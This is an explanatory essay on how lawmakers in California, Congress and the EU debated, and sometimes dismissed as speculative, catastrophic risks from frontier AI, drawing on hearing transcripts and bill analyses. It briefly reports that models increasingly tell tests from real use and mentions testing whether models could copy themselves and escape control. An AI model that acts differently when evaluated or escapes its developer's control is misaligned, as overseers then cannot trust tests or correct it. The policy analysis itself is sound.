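# Dismissal of catastrophic AI risks as speculative in legislative debate

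## The dispute and the meanings of "speculative"

Since 2023, lawmakers in the European Union, California and the United States Congress have debated rules for the most capable artificial intelligence models. The rules aim to prevent mass casualties or very large-scale damage, for example from a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or shut down an electricity grid. Opponents have objected to the rules' cost, drafting and effect on competition, and have repeatedly argued that the harms are speculative.

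An exchange in California in early 2024 shows both the objection and the usual reply. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced SB 1047, a bill to regulate developers of very large AI models. On 11 March, Chamber of Progress (2024), a tech industry association, told the state Senate's Judiciary Committee that the bill forced developers "to engage in speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, described the requirements as "basic precautions such as pre-deployment safety testing and cybersecurity protections" that applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train.

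Both descriptions left things out. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the staff analysis for the 2 April hearing, the bill required much more than testing. Developers who judged a model safe had to certify that under penalty of perjury. Those who could not had to be able to shut the model down, and could not begin training while there was still an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", the bill's term for the disasters it covered. The other description, "machines run amok", fits only one of the harms the bill listed, a model committing crimes on its own. The list also included weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in which the attacker could be a person.

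### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Laws usually identify these models by the computing power used to train them, and SB 1047 set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The committee's examples were OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemini Ultra. But Wiener said in the same document that the largest models so far had probably used only about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold. Part of the dispute arose because he had aimed the bill at the next generation of models, which nobody could test yet.

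Catastrophic risk is the risk that an AI model causes or enables mass casualties or damage on a very large scale, but definitions differ widely on the scale required. California's 2025 law SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage, for instance because a model gave expert-level help with a chemical weapon. For Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, catastrophe starts at about a million deaths or $100 billion. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths as its example. Existential risk is narrower. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, propose reserving the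 term for human extinction, having found that both critics and people worried about the risk use "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. This matters in a legislature because a witness who calls extinction far-fetched has not yet addressed smaller catastrophes, such as a nerve agent attack that kills 51 people.

Present harms are those already documented, such as discrimination, fraud, job loss and deepfakes (for example, fabricated sexual images of real people).

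Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools such as a search engine. If a model only repeats instructions found in any library, its marginal risk is close to zero. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) built a framework for assessing the marginal risk of models that anyone can download, and judged the research of the time insufficient to determine that risk for cyberattacks or bioweapons. SB 53 writes a version of the idea into law by excluding information that is publicly accessible in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). Because the source cannot be another foundation model, a developer cannot argue under SB 53 that a competitor's model would have given the same answer. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*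 (2026) does compare a new open model with rival AI models as well as older tools, so under that framework a model that only matches its competitors adds little risk.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can help with a severely harmful task. In a well-known example from the research institute RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams of researchers play hostile groups planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little appreciable difference to what the teams achieved. The exercise also measured marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what people could do without it. In November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* found that most evaluations still did not systematically compare models with such a baseline.

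### Four claims in one word

Someone who calls a harm speculative may mean only that it has never happened. An industry coalition meant roughly this in 2024 when it asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to veto SB 1047. Its letter, excerpted in Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill*, called the bill's mass-casualty harms "theoretical" and the damage to California's economy "all too real". The economic damage had not happened either, since the bill was not yet law. Each year without a qualifying incident supports the claim that a harm has never happened, though a single such incident would refute it.

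As a statement about the record, "speculative" is easy to check, but it becomes a problem when people use it as a forecast. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those people have imagined but not seen, and those that have occurred. It uses the term "Lucretius problem" for inferring future risks only from past ones. American terrorism insurance is designed to avoid this problem, because insurers must estimate their losses from attacks that never took place. In a 2024 questionnaire, the government asked them to estimate property damage, business interruption and workers' compensation losses from a car bomb scattering 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium at a specific street corner in Atlanta, at eleven on a Tuesday morning. Insurers can attempt an answer because they know a good deal about bombs, radiation and buildings,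 which shows that there can be evidence for a harm that has no precedent.

Some critics make a stronger claim, that there is no good evidence for the harm or no mechanism that would produce it. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's version of this argument. He holds that claims without testable hypotheses are not science, and that "AI will destroy humanity" is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary proof. He also thinks this claim contradicts itself, because the machine would be able to end the world yet so limited that a coding bug derails it. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) similarly distinguishes observable risks, such as job loss and bias, from the risk of a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability whose goals conflict with ours. It finds "zero empirical validation" for the superintelligence risk.

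A causal path from model to harm, broken into testable steps, would count against this claim. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Urbina and others, who turned an AI system built to design medicines into one that generated thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. The experiment supports the design step but provides no evidence that an amateur could make or release such an agent. Results like RAND's support the claim, but only for the model tested, not its successors. They are also weaker evidence than they once were because, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

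Anyone who calls a risk speculative also has to specify which risk they mean. Andreessen's argument is about uncontrollable superintelligence, but a bill may address a different risk. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored SB 1047, told KQED in *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* that people could support the bill without finding Terminator scenarios plausible, because the risk of hackers taking down critical infrastructure was reason enough.

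Someone may accept the mechanism and still say that nobody can estimate the probability. The economist Frank Knight described this condition in 1921: one can list the possible events but cannot attach odds to them. Carpenter and colleagues think frontier AI is worse off than that, since nobody can complete the list. They show where the difficulty bites with a simple model from insurance, in which total losses up to time t are

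X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of catastrophes by time t and each Z is the loss from one of them. An insurer needs a distribution for both, and cannot specify one for Z without some idea of what could go wrong. Drug regulators rarely face this problem because they usually know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, even when they do not know how often a new pill causes them.

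Experts have nevertheless estimated these probabilities. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds, showing them one another's ratings and reasons between rounds. Assuming no further precautions, the panel's average probability of a catastrophe within five years was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, and at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues present these figures as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies, and warn that small changes in the wording of the scale could push a given risk across the 10% line. All 24 risks stayed above 5% even assuming sensible mitigation, and a sceptic might fairly question how well the panel could distinguish between them. Agreement among forecasters with a good record on similar questions would be better evidence that the risk can be estimated, while answers that change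 with the phrasing would be evidence that it can't. But even if the sceptic is right that the risk can't be estimated, it doesn't follow that the risk is small.

The last claim is that the people who warn have an interest in being believed. It came up in May 2023, after Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee how badly the technology could go wrong and asked for regulation. In On the Media's *How the AI Senate Hearing Missed the Mark*, the presenter Brooke Gladstone called the hearing one of the best AI marketing campaigns ever. The journalist Will Oremus agreed, and raised the possibility of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He added that Altman had not welcomed every proposed rule. Altman sidestepped transparency about training data, and did not think AI companies should be liable when their models mislead someone.

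That evidence suits this claim because it shows which rules the person giving the warning will accept and who would pay for them. Warnings that go against the speaker's own interests count against the claim. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the field, left Google largely so that he could speak freely. Swoboda and colleagues add that industries such as tobacco and energy have typically played down their dangers, and that many academics with nothing to sell signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. The same question about interests could be asked of Swoboda and colleagues, since their co-author Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which supported SB 1047, and of Chamber of Progress, which speaks for the companies the bill would bind. Having an interest is a reason to trust a witness less, but it does not make the danger any smaller.

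### Two arguments that do not need the risk to be unreal

The present-harms-first argument holds that lawmakers should deal with documented harms before, or instead of, harms that have not yet occurred. Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from California, complained in a letter that SB 1047 addressed "hypothetical existential risks while largely ignoring demonstrable AI risks" (quoted in Wiener, 2024, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*). She would still have a complaint without the word "hypothetical", because legislatures have limited time and AI is already hurting identifiable people.

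The argument requires a real trade-off between the two kinds of work. Swoboda and colleagues call it the Distraction Argument and reconstruct it as a causal claim that talk of existential risk draws investment into AI, lets tech executives dominate policy, and turns corporate messaging and politicians' bills towards the future, so present victims lose out. They find these links largely unsupported, but allow that some trade-offs exist. Wiener wrote to Lofgren that California considers its bills one at a time, and that some 30 AI bills were still moving through the legislature that session. To support the argument, an opponent would want to show that a measure against deepfakes or discrimination stalled because a bill on catastrophic risk took its place.

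The regulate-uses-not-models argument holds that law should govern what people do with AI, not the development of general-purpose models. Chamber of Progress also made this argument when it faulted SB 1047 for regulating model developers instead of problematic users or applications. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, told KQED that the bill went wrong by "regulating hypothetical risks of the technology rather than concrete risks of actual applications". He combines two objections, that the risks are hypothetical and that the law should target applications, and a person can hold the second without the first. Someone quite sure that AI will help terrorists make pathogens could still want the law to pursue the terrorists and leave the model alone. That person would have to believe that someone later in the chain than the developer can stop the attack in time, and most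 of the disagreement with the bill's supporters is over whether that is true.

### How a bill moves, and where the arguments enter

In the European Union, the European Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, must then agree on the same text. The Council's *The ordinary legislative procedure* explains that Parliament works out its position in committees, while the Council works through a group of national experts and then through the member states' ambassadors. Parliament and the Council negotiate in trilogues, which are informal meetings with the Commission. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025) notes that the EU treaties do not explicitly mention these meetings. Parliament and the Council must each formally approve the result. A government that thinks a risk is hypothetical, or a rule misdirected, can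 argue this in the expert group, among the ambassadors, and again during the trilogues.

California leaves a fuller written record. According to the California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process*, a bill goes through a policy committee, a fiscal committee if it costs money, and a floor vote, which ordinarily takes 21 votes in the Senate or 41 in the Assembly. It then repeats these steps in the other house. Before each hearing, staff write an analysis that typically lists supporters and opponents, and this is how letters enter the record. In the analysis of SB 1047, staff quoted the "speculative fiction" passage and replied that it stood "in direct contrast" to what leading scientists and executives were saying in public. The governor may sign a bill, let it become law unsigned or veto it. Two thirds of each house can override a veto, but the California Budget & Policy Center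 describes overrides as extremely rare, so opponents who lose every vote can still try to persuade the governor to veto the bill.

In Congress, the arguments appear first and most visibly at committee hearings, where invited witnesses submit written statements, speak briefly and take members' questions. To advance a bill, the committee holds a markup, where members vote on amendments and then on sending the bill to the full chamber. Both chambers must pass the same text, and ending debate in the Senate usually takes three fifths of its members. The president can veto the bill, and overriding the veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Few bills get that far. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a bill can advance without a hearing, and committees receive far more bills than they can pursue. The chair chooses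 among them, so an opponent who convinces the chair that a danger is speculative may not need to win a vote.

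## Testimony before Congress, 2023 to 2025

Between May 2023 and September 2024, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held three hearings at which AI researchers and executives warned of catastrophe. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the hearings, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. Senators often thanked the witness and turned to elections, jobs or the power of large tech companies, but none told a witness that the danger was speculative.

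### May 2023: Altman's worst fear and IBM's alternative

The witnesses on 16 May 2023 were Altman; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for criticising current AI. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare. Altman answered by discussing jobs. Marcus pointed out that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told the senators what was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in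 many ways. He gave no mechanism, date or probability. Blumenthal thanked him, and Hawley asked whether language models that predict public opinion could help someone manipulate voters.

Altman became more specific when senators asked him what rules he wanted. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that they might regulate it badly anyway, and that the field had a "berserk wing" that could use AI "to kill all of us". He asked for two or three reforms in plain English. Altman's answer included a licensing agency and tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control. Kennedy asked him for the details in writing. When Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked which capabilities should trigger a licence, Altman named two that could be tested for, the ability to manipulate people's beliefs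 and the ability to help create "novel biological agents".

Montgomery instead proposed what IBM called precision regulation, which meant governing the uses of AI, "not regulating the technology itself". Congress would define the high-risk uses and apply the strictest rules to them. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI. For high-risk uses, they would also have to assess their systems' performance on bias tests and other possible effects on the public. Montgomery thought the EU's draft AI Act had the right idea. She also argued that this approach would be faster, because existing regulators already had authority in their own fields and Congress could address "real risks right now" without first building a new agency.

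Montgomery's argument for regulating uses of AI required Congress to know the dangerous uses in advance, though it did not depend on any danger being hypothetical. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, said that nobody knew them all. Mazie Hirono of Hawaii said that the same tool could write a joke or produce election fraud, and she did not see how regulators could separate the two with a rule about uses. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, could not understand how IBM could oppose an agency for "the most transformative technology maybe ever". When Chris Coons of Delaware said that existing regulators lacked money and legal powers, Montgomery agreed. She answered "Oh, absolutely" when Booker later asked whether she could imagine needing a specialised agency as well.

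Hirono's objection is weaker than it sounds, because a law can punish election fraud whatever tool the fraudster used. Nobody asked Montgomery about a harder case for IBM's proposal, in which someone uses a chatbot to plan a poisoning. The duties she described fall on companies that deploy AI openly, and a poisoner will not file an impact assessment. In that case, precision regulation adds little to the criminal law unless the model's developer also has duties.

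Will Oremus of The Washington Post complained to On the Media that the hearing "really focused more on the speculative harms" than on companies handing decisions to unreliable systems today. His description mostly doesn't match the transcript. Blumenthal opened with a clone of his own voice and a list of harms "we've seen" already, including housing discrimination and impersonation fraud. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota described asking ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington and getting one that sent voters to a made-up address. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked who would pay Garth Brooks if a model learned from his songs. Near the end, Hawley listed harms ranging from job losses to the degradation of elections. He said of the job losses that "this isn't speculative", because IBM had announced that AI might replace 7,800 of its workers.

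Among the witnesses, Marcus remarked that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk", and Altman said they had appropriately spent most of the time on current risks. Oremus had a better point about the witness list. The subcommittee had not invited the members of Google's ethical AI team who had warned years earlier about the biases and energy use of large language models. He was also right about the coverage. The headlines were about Altman's warning, so someone who followed the hearing only in the news could easily have thought that senators spent the morning on rogue AI.

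### July 2023: forecasts with dates

Blumenthal opened the second hearing, on 25 July, by saying that the word he kept hearing from people in Connecticut was "scary", and that "the science fiction image" of a machine out of control riveted them (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He did not dismiss that image, and said the future was "not science fiction or fantasy" and had already arrived.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spoke briefly about present-day bias and misinformation and about autonomous systems that might one day threaten humanity. He spent most of his opening statement on a medium-term danger, the use of AI to misuse biology, which Anthropic had studied with biosecurity experts for six months. He said that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that can't be found on Google or in textbooks, which helps protect the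 public. The models of 2023 could fill in some of those steps, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". If the trend continued for two to three years, he saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them, enabling many more people to carry out large-scale attacks. At the end of the hearing he urged senators to aim for 2025 and 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024".

Amodei's claim was about the risk that models added beyond search engines and textbooks. It was also a forecast of what models would be able to do, so a year without an attack would not refute it. It would be refuted if models in 2026 still could not supply the missing steps. The extrapolation was its weak point, because Amodei gave no measurements in his opening statement and the steps that 2023 models could not do may have been the hardest ones. The RAND exercise, which found little benefit from a language model,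 is consistent with what he said about 2023 models but does not test his forecast about later ones.

Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who did much of the early work behind today's AI, gave a wider range of dates. He and other leading researchers used to think human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could take "a few years or decades". He was worried that it could take only five years. He also said that good regulation might cut the probability of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of a hundred", but he did not tell the senators what the probability was to begin with. A cut from 10% to 0.1% would be worth a great deal of expense and inconvenience, but if the probability started at one in a million, the case for the same rules would depend almost entirely on how bad the outcome was.

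Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, focused on control, asking "How do we maintain power forever over entities more powerful than ourselves?" He gave no date of his own for human-level AI. Designers who give a machine a fixed goal can get the goal wrong, as King Midas did when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. With language models, Russell said, the designers do not know what the goals are, because the models learn by imitating people and probably absorb human goals. Designers of nuclear plants once had to show that a major core accident would happen no more than once in 10,000 years, and now have to show once in 10 million. Russell said AI developers could not produce a figure like that because they did not understand their systems well enough. He thought this lack of understanding was a reason to require recalls and shutdown mechanisms, though a sceptic could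 conclude from it that legislators have no solid evidence to act on.

No senator questioned Amodei's extrapolation or asked Bengio for his calculation. Blumenthal's first question was about threats to the 2024 election because, he said, there is "nothing better than an election to focus the attention of Congress". Hawley asked how much of Anthropic Google owned (at least 10%, according to press reports that Amodei called broadly correct) and whether Google would build Claude into its search engine. Klobuchar asked about fake political videos and about scammers who imitate a granddaughter's voice. Blackburn complained that the country singer Martina McBride had to refresh a Spotify playlist 13 times before a song by a woman appeared. Later Hawley asked about chip factories in Taiwan and about workers in Kenya whom contractors paid between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour to screen violent and sexual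 material for ChatGPT.

These were reasonable questions for a legislator, and some led back to the larger danger. Amodei answered the question about Taiwan by pointing out that new American chip factories would take five to seven years, longer than his forecast allowed. Blumenthal returned to catastrophe in the second round, imagining an AI that decided to poison Washington's water supply. He said such things were "not sort of science fiction anymore" and asked whether countermeasures were within human reach. He had also noticed that Anthropic tested for biological risk with leading experts while another company, as he recalled, used graduate students, and he asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei said testers needed a very high level of expertise, but he thought it mattered more that the tests could change as people learned. This exchange was about as close as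 either 2023 hearing came to examining how to tell whether a catastrophic risk was real.

### September 2024: former insiders

The witnesses on 17 September 2024 had all formerly worked at or helped govern a large AI company. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) contains the exchanges. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the subcommittee that outsiders often treat human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), as "either science fiction or marketing". She said it was a serious goal inside the companies. Many people there thought they might reach it in 10 or 20 years, some thought it could take as little as one to three, and many of the same people believed that success could at worst lead to "literal human extinction". Toner was reporting other people's beliefs, and said she did not know how long there was to prepare.

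William Saunders, who had spent three years at OpenAI, thought AGI was plausible in as little as three years. Asked for predictions at the end, he put the chance of a system that "could be catastrophically dangerous" within about three years at no less than 10%, but said it would probably take longer. His estimate was for a system capable of causing a catastrophe, not for the catastrophe itself. Citing evidence from the week before, he said OpenAI's new o1 model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and called this the first step by any OpenAI system towards biological weapons risk. He also said that for long periods he and hundreds of other employees could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4.

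Margaret Mitchell, who had worked on ethical AI at Google and was now at the AI company Hugging Face, was one of the people Oremus had missed in 2023. She had co-written the paper on the dangers of large language models that Google had tried to suppress. She talked mostly about what developers do not know about their own products. She told Alex Padilla of California that building a model is like baking without a recipe, because developers put in data and get a model out without understanding how the data affects the model. She wanted developers to analyse their data, think through foreseeable uses before they build, and document what a system is for. She said she did not know what "human level intelligence" would mean in an AI system. She thought pursuing AGI might be a mistake, and that it would be better to build models for particular tasks, where people could test and control them.

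Mitchell and Saunders disagreed less than this suggests, since both wanted independent evaluation. Saunders wanted outside testers to look for dangerous capabilities, with stricter requirements once a model reached them. Mitchell agreed with a former OpenAI safety leader's complaint that the company was not preparing properly for its next models. But her doubt about AGI is a real objection to forecasts like Saunders's, because "AGI within three years" means little if nobody can say what would count as AGI. It is a weaker objection to his biological example, because whether a model can help someone reproduce a known pathogen is a question about one task, the kind Mitchell thought people should ask.

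The senators again asked about a wide range of subjects. Hawley asked Toner whether Altman's 2023 assurances about safety testing had been accurate. She said the company's activities could accurately be described that way, and that the important questions were how much testing was enough and who decided. Whether OpenAI was doing enough depended "entirely on how rapidly their research progresses", she said, so even her judgement of present practice rested on a forecast. Klobuchar asked about pay for journalists and about election deepfakes, and Blackburn asked about Meta's use of people's posts to train its models. Blumenthal raised a survey in which one in ten preteens and teenagers said friends or classmates had used AI to make sexual images of other children.

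David Evan Harris, who had worked on election integrity and responsible AI at Meta, told Blumenthal that the date of human-level AI "might not be that important for you". Harris had met people at Russell's conferences who devote their careers to preventing extinction, and he could not decide whether they were right. But he found that he and they both wanted liability for developers, licensing, registration, and technology that shows which content came from an AI. Blumenthal agreed that the date should not matter much, "because right now we're seeing some of the abuses".

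Harris's argument is sound where the measures overlap. A licensing body, for example, could examine both discrimination and biological weapons. But labeling synthetic images would not stop a pathogen, and a schoolgirl whose classmates have made fake nudes of her gets no help from a test of whether a model assists with pathogens. The date also matters more than Blumenthal allowed, because it determines which measures a legislature with limited time should write first.

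### China and the race in 2025

Senators raised China at all three hearings. In 2023 Amodei used the rivalry as an argument for regulation. He said that if the United States secured its chip supply, it would have "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards" on its own companies, according to Hendrix's transcript. Russell, who had just visited China, thought people had slightly overstated the Chinese threat. In September 2024 Hawley told Toner that witness after witness had cited China as a reason for Congress to do little or nothing. She replied that the rivalry was real but had become "an all-purpose excuse to not regulate", according to Hendrix. She said that China was regulating its own industry quite heavily, and that American rules might not slow anything down if they made people trust AI more.

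In 2025 Congress held hearings on the AI race with China itself. On 8 May the Senate Commerce Committee discussed how to win it. Altman testified again and now opposed requiring companies to get government approval before they release a model. The House committee on competition with China held an AI hearing on 25 June. When the debate is about winning, opponents of a safety rule can argue that it would slow the United States down while China keeps going, without having to call the danger speculative. This argument works best against dangers that a lead would reduce, such as a hostile army with better AI, and works badly against loss of control, because a country gains nothing by being the first to build a system it cannot control. Bengio had recognised this in 2023, when he told Blumenthal that the United States should agree on safety measures with China and work on defences with its allies.

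In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, dismissed the risk more plainly when he remarked early in the debate that the danger of AI is not robots with red laser eyes. This is a fair reply to what Blumenthal's constituents imagined, but it does not address what the witnesses described. Amodei's scenario requires a person with bad intentions, a chatbot and a laboratory, and Russell's requires only software with the wrong goal.

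### What the hearings produced

Blumenthal and Hawley introduced the first bill, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, before the July 2023 hearing. Section 230 shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post, and the bill would have made clear that AI companies could not claim that protection. It followed from a question Hawley had asked witnesses in May, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Lawsuits work well for harms such as defamation or bad medical advice, where a victim can identify the company and go to court. They are a weaker tool against mass casualties, because they come afterwards and the damages could be far more than the company is worth, though the threat of a lawsuit might still make a developer more careful.

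The two senators also drew up a framework that was closer to what the witnesses had asked for. It would have licensed companies doing high-risk AI development, created an independent oversight body, required disclosure when people were dealing with AI, and made companies liable for harm. It was still a framework in September 2024, when Blumenthal told the witnesses that he would not hold them to supporting a bill whose text they had not seen, and that he hoped to have the text "very, very shortly".

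Bills against present harms had also stalled. Klobuchar had two bills on AI in elections, one to ban deepfakes of candidates and one to require labels on political advertisements, and both had cleared the Senate Rules Committee. By her count, eighteen or nineteen states had already passed similar measures. She told the September 2024 hearing that the bills were not reaching the floor because Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, objected to them. She did not mention worry about far-off catastrophe as an obstacle, although one would expect it to affect bills like these if it were crowding out laws against present harms.

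## The EU AI Act negotiations of 2023

When Altman testified in Washington in May 2023, the European Union had been working on its AI Act since the European Commission proposed it in April 2021. The Commission's draft sorted AI systems by use. Companies that supplied AI for a high-risk purpose, such as screening job applicants, would face strict duties, while makers of most other systems would face few or none. Boine and Rolnick pointed out in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (2023) that the draft relied heavily on a system's "intended purpose". A model such as GPT-3 had no particular purpose. If a firm built a recruitment tool on it, the firm would have to comply with the Act, but OpenAI, which made the model, would not.

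So the EU started from roughly the position that IBM recommended to the Senate, and supporters of rules for models had to argue for changing it. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) traces how the national governments in the Council moved first. Slovenia, which chaired the Council in late 2021, kept general-purpose AI outside the law unless someone sold or used it for a regulated application. France chaired next and proposed some duties for general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses. The Czech Republic then proposed applying all the high-risk duties to those systems. In June 2023 Parliament went further with a new Article 28b, which put duties on developers of foundation models regardless of how the models were used. By November, France was leading the opposition to rules of this kind.

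### Present-harm researchers ask for rules on models

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk from AI, made an early case for covering the models. According to Open Future's *Future of Life Institute's paper on GPAI* (2022), the institute argued that the AI Act should cover general-purpose systems by default because software spreads into new areas much faster than the EU can adopt new laws. The next month, in *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (2022), its researcher Risto Uuk and Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights group, warned that leaving these systems out endangered fundamental rights as well as safety.

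In April 2023, people who study harms that have already happened made a much fuller case. Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023) made it in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*, a brief led partly by the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. Timnit Gebru had led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. According to Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*, 57 institutions and individuals joined the lead authors. The brief does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or machines escaping control.

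Gebru and colleagues started from what general-purpose models had already done, which included producing hate speech against minorities and memorising and repeating phone numbers, addresses and medical documents. A company that adapts such a model inherits these faults and usually cannot inspect the training data that caused them, though the original developer can. If the law applied only to applications, the developer would profit from every product built on its model without being responsible for any of them.

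They also objected to an exemption in the Council's version, which let a developer avoid its duties by excluding all high-risk uses in the instructions, provided it had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. Gebru and colleagues compared this to privacy notices, which websites publish and hardly anyone reads. They argued for regulating the models themselves because no regulator can imagine every use, so it is safer to look for problems in a model before anyone has adapted it. Cory Booker made much the same point to IBM's witness a month later.

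The claim that these harms "can only be addressed in the GPAI model itself" goes too far. A company selling a chatbot can filter phone numbers out of its answers without retraining the model. But every company that uses the model then has to build the filter, and those that can't or don't will leak the numbers. The argument is stronger for training data, which a downstream company cannot correct.

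American opponents of safety bills often argued that lawmakers should address present harms first and regulate how AI is used. But Gebru and colleagues wanted lawmakers to address discrimination and privacy, so they opposed a law that covered only uses.

### Competitiveness, legal design and doubts about the risk

On 30 June 2023, two weeks after Parliament adopted its position, more than 150 executives asked the EU to scale back the proposed rules. They included the heads of Renault and Siemens, as well as Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist (Fortune, 2023). LeCun is one of three researchers often called the godfathers of AI, and the other two, Hinton and Bengio, had signed public warnings about the technology.

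The *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission* is mostly about competition. The executives predicted that Parliament's rules would drive innovative companies abroad, scare off investors and open a "critical productivity gap" with the United States. They also wrote that "we know very little about the real risks" of generative AI, or about its business model and applications. They concluded that the law should state broad principles and leave the details to an expert body that could revise them.

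Ignorance of the risks is a better reason for flexible rules than for no rules, and the signatories seem to have recognized this. They agreed that lawmakers must hold developers to a duty of care in building models and require them to carry out safety tests before releasing new ones. The three founders of Mistral AI, a new French company building language models, signed the letter. So did Cédric O, who is listed only as a former French minister.

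The negotiators nevertheless kept working towards rules for models. On 24 October Parliament's negotiators dropped their plan to impose the same duties on all foundation models, and the two sides seemed close to agreeing on tiers, with stricter duties for the most powerful. Spain, then chairing the Council, produced a draft on 5 November. According to Kohn and van Neerven, the draft would have required every provider to publish technical documentation and show that it had respected copyright. Providers of the most powerful models would also have had to register them, assess systemic risks and submit to audits.

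At a technical meeting on 10 November, France, Germany and other large countries asked to withdraw the whole approach, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*. Parliament's representatives walked out. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, said that on that day he would have put the Act's chance of passing at "maybe 0% or 10%" (interview in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*).

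Italy joined France and Germany in setting out an alternative in a short informal paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They wrote that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such" and that the "inherent risks" were in the applications. They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and also opposed two tiers, without giving a separate reason for the latter. They argued from the design of the law, which ranked risks by use, and from their wish to have European companies at the front of the field. They did not call any risk hypothetical or speculative.

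They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Each developer would have to publish a model card, a document describing how the model works, what it can do and where it fails. It would typically include the number of parameters, the intended use, bias studies and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. A governance body could help write guidelines and check the cards, and companies could report a developer that broke the code. There would be no penalties at first, but if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and did not correct the problem, the EU could consider a system of sanctions after an observation period and an impact assessment.

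The three governments and Gebru and colleagues, in their AI Now paper, both used the word "inherent" but disagreed about where the inherent risks were. They agreed that there was no settled way to test these models. Gebru and colleagues therefore wanted broad scrutiny of developers that did not depend on a few narrow benchmarks, while the governments took the uncertainty as a reason to wait before imposing binding rules. Waiting does little harm if the failures are small and visible, such as a model card that omits a known bias. It would be a poor way to learn about a failure that killed people, a possibility the governments' paper does not discuss.

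Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, came closest to denying that there was a problem. In October he told a conference that his company's models were a tool, "almost as a programming language", and that the people who built applications had to make them safe, according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). In a statement on 16 November, which the programmer Simon Willison (2023) copied to his blog, Mensch compared a foundation model to an engine. He said that the law bans malware but does not regulate the C programming language, in which malware can be written. He added that "nothing in their behaviour", meaning that of foundation models, "justifies a change in the regulatory framework".

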